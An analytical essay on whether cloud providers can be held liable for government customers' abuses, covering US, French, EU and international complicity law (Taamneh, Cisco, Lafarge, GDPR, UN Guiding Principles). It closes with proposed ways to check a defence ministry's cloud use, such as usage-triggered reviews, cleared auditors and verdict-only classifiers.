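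An account that a customer opens without talking to anyone resembles Twitter's service. *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, a 2025 briefing for investors, reports that Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company implicated in the repression of Uyghurs, registered for Azure through a self-service portal in 2018. Under the reasoning in *Taamneh*, Microsoft would have a good defence for that account. Its defence would be weaker for a segregated area that its engineers helped to design for one intelligence unit, with daily contact between the company and the unit.

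The terrorism law itself covers only attacks by organisations that the US government has designated as terrorist, so nobody could use it to sue over an allied army's conduct. But courts may apply the reasoning to other claims against suppliers.

Cisco's position in *Cisco v. Doe* was closer to that of a cloud provider that builds to order. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China persecutes, sued the network equipment maker in 2011. They alleged that it had designed a system to identify them online, knowing that officials would use the results to arrest and torture them. They also alleged that Cisco marketed its products in China as useful for the campaign against Falun Gong, and that its engineers in California kept upgrading the system. No court has tried these allegations.

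The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) ended the claims on 23 June without deciding what Cisco knew. The plaintiffs had relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain international-law claims in US courts. The court held by six votes to three that judges may not create new kinds of claim under it, because that power belongs to Congress and such suits can interfere with foreign policy. Eight justices also agreed that a separate law on torture covers torturers but not those who aid them. Cisco had not disputed that international law recognises liability for aiding such crimes, as Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in her dissent.

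A Palestinian could therefore no longer sue an American cloud provider under the Alien Tort Statute for aiding war crimes, even with an email in which its chief executive admitted knowing about them. The plaintiff could still bring an ordinary negligence claim or sue in a foreign court, but both options have obstacles.

Concerns about national security can also end a case before anyone examines what the supplier knew. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit that accused Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary, of planning flights on which the CIA took prisoners to be tortured. The court decided that a trial would risk exposing state secrets. In 2008 Congress had given telephone companies immunity for helping the National Security Agency with warrantless surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A company that supplies the Pentagon might benefit from similar protection whether or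 not it knew how its products were being used.

### Complicity in international crimes

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets a high standard for convicting people who help others commit war crimes, crimes against humanity or genocide. Article 25(3)(c) covers those who assist "for the purpose of facilitating the commission of such a crime". Lawyers disagree about what "purpose" means. On a strict reading, the helper must want the crime to happen, so an executive who knew about it but cared only about revenue would not be guilty under this clause. On a looser reading, it may be enough that the helper knows of someone's criminal plan and intends the help to be useful to that person.

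Another clause, Article 25(3)(d), covers people who contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose. Under this clause, knowing that the group intends to commit the crime is enough. The statute defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events, so awareness of a risk alone probably does not qualify. The ICC can try executives but not companies.

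The UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda asked only whether the helper knew about the crime and contributed substantially to it. Several national courts have convicted suppliers on a similar basis. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm supplied the pesticide Zyklon B to Auschwitz, after hearing evidence that he knew the SS was killing people with it. In 2007 a Dutch appeals court convicted Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes. He had sold Saddam Hussein's government more than a thousand tonnes of a chemical that has civilian uses but can also be used to make mustard gas. The court acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of any genocidal intent.

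Van Anraat's case is uncomfortable for cloud providers because, like them, he sold a dual-use product to a government. But a prosecutor would find it harder to link data storage to a crime than to link chemicals to one. The Rome Statute does not list recording everyone's phone calls as a crime in itself, so the prosecutor would have to show that the archive helped someone commit a crime it does list, such as persecution or an unlawful attack. Israeli intelligence sources said that the army used Unit 8200's archive to plan airstrikes, but some of those strikes may have been lawful. A Microsoft manager could have known about the mass surveillance without knowing about any war crime.

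### The Lafarge cases

France has gone further than most countries in applying these ideas to a company. Lafarge, a French cement maker, kept a plant running in northern Syria during the civil war by paying the armed groups around it, including Islamic State. A lower court dropped the charge of complicity in crimes against humanity, reasoning that Lafarge had paid to keep the plant open and had not meant to associate itself with Islamic State's crimes.

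The Court of Cassation's *Appeal No 19-87.367* (2021) overturned that reasoning. France's highest criminal court held that accomplices need only know that others are committing or about to commit such crimes and that their own help makes this easier, even if they don't share or approve of the plan. The same rule applies to companies and individuals. Opinio Juris' *Multinational Lafarge Facing Unprecedented Charges for International Crimes* (2022) explains that the court treated the wish to do business as a motive, and motive has no bearing on intent under French law. The ruling concerned only whether the charge could stand. After further appeals, the court upheld the charge in January 2024, according to ECCHR (2025), a human rights group that helped bring the case. The investigation is still open.

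In a separate case about financing terrorism, the Paris Criminal Court convicted Lafarge and eight people on 13 April 2026. It fined the company €1.125 million and sentenced former executives to between three and six years in prison. Kiefer and Lavite (2026), in *An unprecedented verdict*, report that the payments came to about €5.5 million. They work for the two organisations that brought the original complaint, so they are not neutral. In their account, the court found that knowing what the armed groups did was enough to prove the executives' intent, even though they had acted for profit and did not share the groups' beliefs. It also refused to treat the Syrian subsidiary as a separate business, because Lafarge controlled it in practice.

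The convictions are not final. All the defendants appealed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Lafarge and former CEO appeal conviction for financing armed groups in Syria* (2026). On 26 May the Cour d'appel de Paris released the former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, and his deputy, Christian Herrault, under judicial supervision. The court decided only that it could ensure they attended the new trial without keeping them in prison, according to its *Demandes de mise en liberté dans le dossier de financement du terrorisme* (2026).

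If a French court had jurisdiction over a cloud provider, wanting only the revenue would therefore be no defence, but ignorance still could be. Islamic State's crimes were notorious, and it could spend the money Lafarge paid it on any of them. An army also does lawful work, such as paying pensions and defending civilians, so a provider could know that soldiers had committed crimes without knowing that its servers had helped them do so.

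The ruling on Lafarge's subsidiary could matter to Microsoft, whose senior executives reportedly suspected that staff in Israel had not told them everything. If a court found that headquarters tightly controlled a subsidiary, it might hold the parent company responsible for what the subsidiary did. Proof that local managers had deceived headquarters would make it harder to hold the parent responsible.

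### Knowledge in US export rules

The US Export Administration Regulations define knowledge more broadly. Their definition includes "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact is true, which officials may infer from a company's conscious disregard of facts it already has or its wilful avoidance of new ones. An exporter that consciously ignores its own records can therefore be treated as knowing what they show, even if it took no active steps to stay ignorant, as *Global-Tech* required.

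The Commerce Department, which enforces the rules, also tells exporters to look for "red flags", such as a customer who won't explain what a product is for, and to make inquiries when they find one. They must not "self-blind" by discouraging customers from volunteering information. A company policy of avoiding bad news won't protect the company and will usually make its punishment worse.

This definition matters only where a rule restricts sales that the exporter knows are for a particular use. Most of those rules concern weapons of mass destruction, or military and intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and they don't restrict ordinary sales to Israel's army or the Pentagon. If the definition applied to everything a cloud provider does, Microsoft could have had trouble explaining why it did not ask about an interception unit's fast-growing archive of audio. The department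 has also advised since 2009 that renting out computing power is not generally an export in itself, although shipping chips to a foreign data centre is. In May 2025 it warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a customer was training an AI model for certain Chinese military purposes. The rules show that a legal duty to notice warning signs can work, but they seldom impose one on a provider for the customers discussed here.

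### European rules for hosts

Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores other people's information is not liable for illegal content or activity if it has no "actual knowledge" of it and acts quickly once it finds out. If someone claims damages, the company must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Article 8 bars governments in the EU from imposing a general obligation on these companies to monitor what they store or look for illegal activity.

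A European police force that rented storage for unlawfully intercepted calls would be a clearer example than the Israeli ministry, because the act covers services offered to customers in the EU. The provider would not have to search the force's files, and it would not lose its protection just because it knew that some police forces break the law. But a complaint that identified the account and explained why the recordings were illegal could give it actual knowledge, and it would then have to act or risk liability.

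Under Article 7, a host keeps its protection when it investigates on its own initiative in good faith, though it still has to act on what it learns. This largely removes the worry, which providers sometimes raise, that looking would make them responsible for what they found. The protection also assumes that the host's role is neutral. A provider whose engineers designed the police force's archive and tuned its searches might have had too active a role to qualify.

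### Data protection and the Irish complaint

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a cloud customer is usually the "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, and the provider is the "processor", which handles the data on the customer's instructions. A processor that starts using the data for its own purposes becomes a controller and takes on heavier duties. This partly supports Microsoft's statement that data protection is the reason it doesn't monitor workloads. If its staff opened a ministry's files to check for abuse, the company would need a legal basis.

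But the GDPR also requires the provider to know certain things. Its contract must state the purpose of the processing, the type of personal data and the categories of people the data are about. If the provider thinks an instruction breaks data protection law, it must tell the customer immediately. A provider that has followed these rules should have a document describing whose data it holds and why, even if it has never opened a file. The description may be vague or false, but having it would make it harder for the provider to tell a regulator that it had no idea what the data were.

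In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's Data Protection Commission to investigate Microsoft's processing of Palestinians' data for the Israeli army. The commission normally takes the lead on Microsoft because the company's main European establishment is in Ireland. The GDPR applies to processors established in the EU wherever the people whose data they process live, so it can protect Palestinians whose calls were on a server in the Netherlands. European regulators have said in joint guidance that the EU must not become a "data haven" for foreign controllers. The commission can demand the contract, the customer's instructions and access to personal data that it needs for its work. Fines for breaking a processor's duties can reach 2 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

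The regulator could fine Microsoft over an inadequate contract or an unlawful transfer of data out of the EU without deciding what anyone at the company knew about mass surveillance.

Microsoft might argue that intelligence work is exempt from the GDPR. The regulation does not cover activities outside the scope of EU law, and the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. A French intelligence agency could rely on this, though the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that private companies don't automatically share the exemption when a state orders them to hand over data. In *Schrems II* (2020), the court added that the treaty clause concerns only the EU's own members, so Israel's national security doesn't exempt a processor in Ireland or the Netherlands on that ground. The EU's AI Act has a much wider exemption. It does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military,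 defence or national security purposes, even if they come from private companies.

### The UN Guiding Principles

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, describe three ways a company can be involved in harm. If a provider's own staff listened to phone calls and sold what they heard, the provider would cause the harm to privacy. If it worked with a government unit to design an archive for the unit's unlawful mass surveillance, it would probably contribute to the harm. If the unit wrote its reports in ordinary word-processing software, the software's maker might only be directly linked to the harm through its product.

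Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a company that causes or contributes to harm should stop and help remedy the harm to victims. A company that is only linked to the harm should use whatever influence it has over the customer and, if that fails, consider ending the relationship. The UN human rights office has advised that a linked company can become a contributor if it learns of continuing abuse and, over time, fails to take reasonable steps. A company would gain little under the principles by staying ignorant to avoid this, because it should already be carrying out due diligence.

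UN guidance from 2022 calls for "heightened" due diligence where there is armed conflict. This means that companies should study the conflict itself, including who is fighting and how a product might change the fighting, as well as the risks to individuals. A cloud provider might therefore review a defence ministry's account again when a war begins, instead of relying on the answers it got when it signed the contract.

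Microsoft had received similar advice before the war in Gaza. In 2023, the law firm Foley Hoag assessed Microsoft's work for US law enforcement and immigration agencies and found no direct evidence that the company's products had caused or contributed to harm. One of its 23 recommendations was that Microsoft consider reviewing its business with military agencies. Two years later, the investors' briefing found no public sign that Microsoft had carried out such a review. Foley Hoag also noted that Microsoft's teams did not usually follow a formal process for identifying human rights risks, which may help explain how one part of the company could miss what another part knew.

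The principles are not a treaty, and nobody can fine a company for breaking them. A 2024 EU directive made some due diligence compulsory, but it focuses on suppliers and the distribution of goods and does not cover what customers do with a cloud service. Good due diligence may help a company show in court that it took reasonable steps. But it also produces documents that prosecutors can read, as Google's 2021 reports illustrate, so a company's lawyers may prefer that its staff write less down.

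### Should a provider police a government?

Providers have respectable reasons for not wanting to monitor how customers use their services. Customers trust them with secrets, and a company that searched a ministry's files for human rights violations could search a newspaper's or a hospital's too. Providers also say they are neutral suppliers and that elected governments answer to voters and courts for how they use technology. The Pentagon made a similar argument when it objected to Anthropic having a veto over military operations.

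Berger doubts that courts and internal watchdogs reliably restrain security agencies, especially in wartime, so a company that controls the infrastructure may be one of the few checks left. But he also warns that a foreign company that can shut down a programme without warning may cut off something lawful and necessary. Agencies may respond by avoiding such suppliers. Israeli military officials told the press that Unit 8200 had backed up its data before Microsoft acted and had lost no operational capability. If that is true, the decision affected Microsoft's own involvement more than it affected the surveillance.

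Critics reply that a provider can no longer claim to be neutral once it has foreseen a particular abuse, adapted its product to the customer who might commit it, and then read public reports that the abuse is happening. They think facts like those reported about Google and Microsoft in Israel create a duty to ask, even if the law doesn't yet impose one.

The critics have the better argument on whether providers should ask customers how they use the service. Privacy is a strong reason for a provider not to open a customer's files, but it is no reason to avoid asking what is in them or rereading its own emails. The argument from democracy also has limits, because Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza can't vote in Israeli elections and so have no say over the government that records their calls. The providers' case is stronger once a company has asked and must decide what to do with the answer,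 because selling software gives it no special expertise in judging what counts as mass surveillance.

### Shareholders and warning letters

A shareholder proposal at Microsoft's 2025 annual meeting asked the board to report on how well the company's due diligence prevents, identifies and addresses customers' misuse of its AI and cloud services. The board opposed it and said that the company's programme was already "firmly aligned" with the Guiding Principles, according to The National's *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal* (2025). A month before the vote, Microsoft announced stronger human rights checks and the Trusted Technology Review channel for employees in its *Additional Proxy Materials (DEFA14A)* (2025). The proposal failed with 26.34 per cent in favour, as PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation* records.

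Shareholders filed the proposal again in 2026. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) says that its 56 filers hold more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, compared with $80 million the year before. Shareholders were due to vote on it on 8 December 2026. The proposal only requested a report, which the board could decline to write even if a majority voted in favour.

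The filers make a good case that Microsoft's checks failed, but they overstate what the company has admitted. In the proposal text published by IPJC, a Catholic social-justice group, they claim that Microsoft confirmed it was storing mass surveillance data on Palestinians. Microsoft confirmed only "elements" of the press reports, and it never opened the files. The filers' criticism of how Microsoft treated employees who objected is stronger. Microsoft's new reporting channel depends on people being willing to use it, but the company fired four workers in 2025 after protests over its work for Israel, and the filers argue that this may discourage others from reporting abuse.

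A coalition of legal groups has directed its warnings at Microsoft's executives. In December 2025, several of the groups sent the company a formal notice about its work for the Israeli government. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) describes a second notice, which they sent on 7 December 2026, the evening before the annual meeting. The groups wrote that there is a "reasonable and credible basis" to conclude that Microsoft's contracts contribute to genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. They asked the company to publish its full findings on Unit 8200, let independent investigators examine all its Israeli government contracts, and end any services that may contribute to violations.

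Such letters can make a later claim of ignorance harder to believe. If a prosecutor charged an executive under a law that requires knowledge, the letters would be dated evidence of what that person had been told. But they wouldn't by themselves prove knowledge, because an executive can read an accusation and honestly disbelieve it. Under *Global-Tech*, a prosecutor would still have to prove that the executive thought the crimes were very probable and took steps to avoid confirming them. A letter that named an account, a unit and a particular operation would be harder to dismiss than a general accusation that the company was contributing to genocide.

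## Ways to check a government's use without reading its secrets

An executive can more easily dismiss a letter accusing a customer of war crimes when only the customer can check whether the accusation is true. Several arrangements would let someone else check while keeping most or all of the customer's secrets. They differ in who checks and how much that person can learn about the purpose of the customer's work.

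One example can test all of these checks. A defence ministry starts the year with 38 terabytes in a provider's cloud. Every month it adds a million hours of speech at telephone quality, about 29 terabytes, and deletes nothing. After a year it holds about 384 terabytes, ten times what it started with. During the year it also begins sending the recordings to the provider's transcription service. Suppose the recordings are the phone calls of everyone in a region, which breaks the provider's terms, and nobody at the provider knows this.

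### Rules on identifying customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies identify their foreign customers, much as banks do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require US companies that rent out computing and storage to verify these customers' identities, keep records, and ensure that foreign resellers do the same. They would also have to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the reporting duty would apply even if a company knew only that such training was highly probable.

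The proposal never became law, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation. On 8 December 2026, Microsoft's Brad Smith was due to call again for a legal duty to screen customers who develop AI and report suspicious behaviour, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). He presented it as a way to limit harmful AI development by US rivals, mainly China.

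Even if the 2024 proposal had passed, it would have done little in the example. The provider already knows that its customer is a defence ministry, and it would have had to report only the training of AI models, not the use of a finished model for transcription. The rule on resellers could have helped if the ministry bought through a foreign integrator, because the integrator would have had to identify the real customer.

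Other proposals focus on how much computing a customer uses. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends that providers keep records, verify what customers report and, in some cases, cut off customers who break the rules. Its proposal targets projects that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars and excludes ready-made AI services. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits that calculate each customer's total computing by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, their utilization rate and the length of time they were used.

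These methods would overlook the ministry because transcription needs little computing. If one chip can transcribe 100 hours of speech in an hour, a plausible speed for current models, the ministry needs only about 14 chips. By comparison, a US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 sets a threshold equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will use their chips to provide more computing than this to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The rule gives data centres a reason to find out who owns their customers, but no reason to find out what those customers are doing.

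The Cloud Security Act, a bill that two members of the US House introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill is aimed at China. The department might have little wish to act on a report about a US ally's ministry, and a provider that reported the Pentagon would be reporting one part of the US government to another.

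A ministry gives up almost no secrecy by identifying itself to a provider, though some object to identification rules on behalf of other customers. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an argument that such rules conflict with privacy law. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it had tried to make its proposal consistent with that law.

### Making the customer state its purpose

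A contract can require the customer to declare what it will use the service for and to certify each year that it has kept to the terms. The answers are useful only if the provider asks specific questions, such as whose data the customer will store, what law allows this, and whether the data include people the customer doesn't individually suspect of anything. A named official would sign the answers and update them whenever the customer added a service or its storage doubled.

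The ministry would reveal the kind of work it does but not its targets or methods. Some governments would consider even that too much, since the existence of a bulk interception programme may be secret. If the ministry refused to answer, the provider would at least know that it was selling without knowing the kind of work involved.

Suppose the ministry declares that the recordings come from a helpline for a million military pensioners. To fill a million hours, each pensioner would have to make 20 three-minute calls a month, which is too many to be believable. The provider could ask for an explanation and, if the contract allowed it, suspend the service until it got one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests a similar test for AI companies, such as one that says it spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

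A more plausible lie, such as claiming to monitor foreign radio, would be harder to catch. The ministry could also write "national security" on the form, and the provider would learn nothing about the actual use.

Cloud companies may like customer declarations because they save the work of checking. The i2Coalition, an industry group, asked the Commerce Department in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) to let providers rely on customers' own certifications about AI models. But a provider that may rely on a certification has little reason to compare it with the customer's bill. Declarations are more useful if providers must also investigate when their own records contradict them.

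### Reviews that start automatically

A provider can decide in advance which events will make it re-examine a customer, such as a war, a jump in consumption, or a credible report of abuse. Microsoft is reconsidering what should trigger extra checks.

A consumption trigger based on quarterly growth can miss a large but steady increase. Suppose a review starts whenever storage doubles within three months. In the example, storage rises from 38 to about 125 terabytes in the first quarter, so the review starts early. A ministry whose storage grew by a steady 21 per cent a month would also reach ten times its original storage in a year, but it would never trigger a review because its storage would grow by only about 78 per cent a quarter. Comparing storage with the amount at signing would be safer, since in both cases the total would have tripled within about six months.

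The reviewers would read the provider's business records, speak to the engineers who work on the account, and ask the ministry to explain the growth. They might learn the purpose, and the ministry would reveal no secrets unless it chose to answer. If it gave no convincing answer, the provider could refuse to add transcription, which would make the ministry's archive much harder to search.

Tenfold growth in a government's cloud use often has an innocent cause, such as a ministry moving its old paper files and satellite images to the cloud. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* casts doubt on whether misuse will always involve enough computing to stand out to a cloud provider. This matters less for armies and intelligence agencies, because a provider has relatively few of them as customers and could feasibly review each one.

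The bigger weakness is that the reviewers work for a company that profits from the growth, and this ministry would be one of its best customers. Reviewers would be more independent if they reported to the board instead of the sales department. The company could also publish how many reviews it started and how many led to a change in service. It should define a "credible report" before one appears. Otherwise it could dismiss an embarrassing article by deciding afterward that it wasn't specific enough.

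### Logs for a cleared auditor

Somebody usually has to look at the recordings to find out what is in them, but that person doesn't have to work for the provider. The ministry could keep detailed logs of what it stored, who searched it and under what legal authority, and let an auditor with a security clearance inspect them on its premises. The auditor would give the provider one of three answers agreed in advance: the use is within the terms, it is outside them, or the auditor could not tell. Without the third answer, the provider might mistake an obstructed audit for a clean one.

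The auditor could listen to a random sample of the 20 million calls. If one recording in a hundred came from someone the ministry had no authority to record, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. In the example nearly all the calls would be of this kind, so a few dozen would probably be enough. The auditor could also see which officials had used the recordings and sometimes what happened next, so an audit can show what the recordings were used for and sometimes the effect. The provider would learn only the audit's conclusion, and could then end the service or demand that the ministry delete the archive.

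The ministry might show the auditor incomplete logs, but the auditor can check them against the provider's bill, which gives an independent total. If the bill shows a million hours of transcription and the logs account for 700,000, the auditor can ask about the other 300,000. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a more thorough check, in which outsiders record a short code computed from all the traffic entering or leaving a data centre. The operator can later prove that its logs match the traffic, and can't secretly leave anything out.

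AI companies have also begun to admit resident inspectors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four outside organisations would examine the company's models and safeguards. The organisations have rules on scope, a secure place to work, a way to settle disputes and limits on conflicts of interest. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. They examine OpenAI, not its customers. Giving the ministry a similar power to remove information would be dangerous because it might consider the main finding confidential, so the provider should insist that the auditor's three possible answers can't be edited.

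An auditor also depends on the state for clearance. The state could withdraw it or choose an auditor who never finds problems. A provider can reduce these risks by helping to select the auditor and treating a missing report as a reason to suspend the service.

### Programs that report only a verdict

A program could do the reading instead of a person. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scheme like this for treaties between states. One state writes a classifier that the other must run on its AI systems' work, and the classifier returns only "permitted" or "not permitted". A committee examines the flagged cases on an air-gapped system.

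For the ministry, the classifier could run in shielded hardware next to the transcription program and compare the phone numbers attached to the recordings with the ministry's list of authorised targets. If fewer than 95 per cent of the calls involved a listed number, it would report "not permitted" at the end of the month. Attestation would let the provider confirm that the ministry was running the agreed program. The provider would receive a "not permitted" report for the first month of transcription, without anyone outside the ministry seeing a call or a target's name.

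Even short verdicts can leak secrets if there are too many of them. One yes-or-no answer a month can carry at most one bit of information, but a separate answer for each of 20 million calls could carry 20 million bits, or 2.5 megabytes, which is enough to smuggle out a long list of names. The ministry should therefore prefer a single monthly verdict, and it will want proof that nothing else leaves the machine.

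Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, built a system that could supply much of that proof. Before any data derived from a user leave the shielded area, the system records their exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can inspect. The user can detect any change the provider makes to the log. The extra recording slowed tasks by 0.44 per cent in a test where an AI agent often contacts outside services. But the design relies on the hardware maker and doesn't cover information that leaks through the timing of operations. Shiina and colleagues also assume that fear of discovery will stop a provider from hiding secrets in an innocent-looking message, which an intelligence agency would be less willing to assume.

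The provider also has reason for distrust. The ministry could put everyone in the region on its target list, and the program would approve every call. A cleared auditor would notice a target list with millions of names on it. The ministry could also transcribe the calls on its own computers, where the program doesn't run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests chips that issue signed receipts for their work. These could show that a particular safeguard had been running, but receipts from the provider's chips wouldn't cover work done on the ministry's computers.

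If the program reported a violation, the ministry might call it a false alarm, and the provider couldn't check because it has no access to the calls. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing has the same problem. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), considers the design entirely feasible but hard to verify, because the supplier has only the alert while the details of the case stay with the customer. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who works on such systems, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. A verdict-only program is probably most useful for deciding when to send in the auditor.

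### Governments that refuse or leave

Few states would let a foreign company's employees audit their intelligence work. Israel's terms for Nimbus left Google and Amazon little room to object to a use, and *Governing Through the Cloud* acknowledges that oversight by US providers could make it harder for them to sell to foreign governments. But only the audit and the verdict program involve the ministry's secrets, and neither requires the provider's staff to read them. If a ministry also rejects declarations and triggered reviews, it is refusing to answer questions about its bill. The provider can then decline the contract, though a competitor may accept it.

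A customer can also leave after signing, as the Israeli ministry reportedly planned to do when Microsoft disabled some of its services. The amount of data alone would not have prevented this, because 11,500 terabytes takes about 11 days to transfer at 100 gigabits a second. Some companies that commented on the US identification rules before 2024 similarly warned that foreign customers would switch to foreign clouds.

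If every provider had to follow the same rules, customers would have fewer places to go, but they could still divide the work, storing calls with one company and transcribing them with another. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore says that audits of computing would probably need a platform on which providers share information. An intelligence agency would lose significant secrecy under this arrangement, because several companies, and anyone who hacked them, could see how fast its archive was growing. Dividing the work is less effective against whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that whistleblower programmes could work even when AI development is spread over many small sites. In the example above, a ministry engineer who connects the storage and transcription services knows about both.

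Governments also worry that a company able to check their work could interfere with it. The Pentagon treated Anthropic as a security risk partly for this reason. The worry applies very little to a usage meter, which only counts. It is more reasonable for a verdict program, which runs beside secret data and needs updates. A malicious update could leak the data or block the work, so the ministry could insist on inspecting every new version before installing it.

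The provider could still suspend the service. A contract could require, say, 90 days' notice and a hearing first, so that an army wouldn't lose a system in the middle of an operation. In the example, the ministry would record another three million hours of calls during those 90 days. A notice period that satisfied both the army and the people being recorded would be hard to find.

### Courts and legislatures

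Many of these difficulties would be smaller if a public body did the checking. Britain already has one for interception, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office. It employs judges, whose approval is required for the most intrusive warrants, and inspectors, who examine the intelligence agencies' records. They have clearances and legal powers to demand documents, whichever cloud company the agency uses. They also answer to the public more directly than a cloud company does.

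A public inspector mainly checks whether an agency obeyed its own country's law. If that law allows the agency to record everyone in a foreign or occupied region, the inspector could read every log and correctly report that the programme was lawful, even if the provider's terms forbid it. Berger, who doubts that courts reliably restrain security agencies, suggests that US lawmakers consider whether the federal government should have a say when a company cuts off a security agency. That could prevent reckless decisions by companies, but also let a government protect an ally's surveillance programme from a supplier's objections.

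A public inspector and the provider should probably divide the work of checking. The inspector is the right person to read secret files and judge whether a warrant was valid. The provider is better placed to notice that an account has grown tenfold, and it should have to ask the customer why. If the growth remains unexplained, the law could require the provider to report it to the customer's own watchdog, which has the clearance to investigate. The customer would give up very little secrecy. Where no independent watchdog exists, or the law doesn't protect the people under surveillance, the provider would have to decide for itself whether to keep selling to that customer.

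In April 2026, Axios reported that the US Congress was far from passing any limits on military AI and that campaigners hoped to add some to the annual defence policy bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wanted a "five-second rule" to give people at least a few seconds to consider what an AI weapon proposes. An inspector would need timed records of each approval to enforce this rule.
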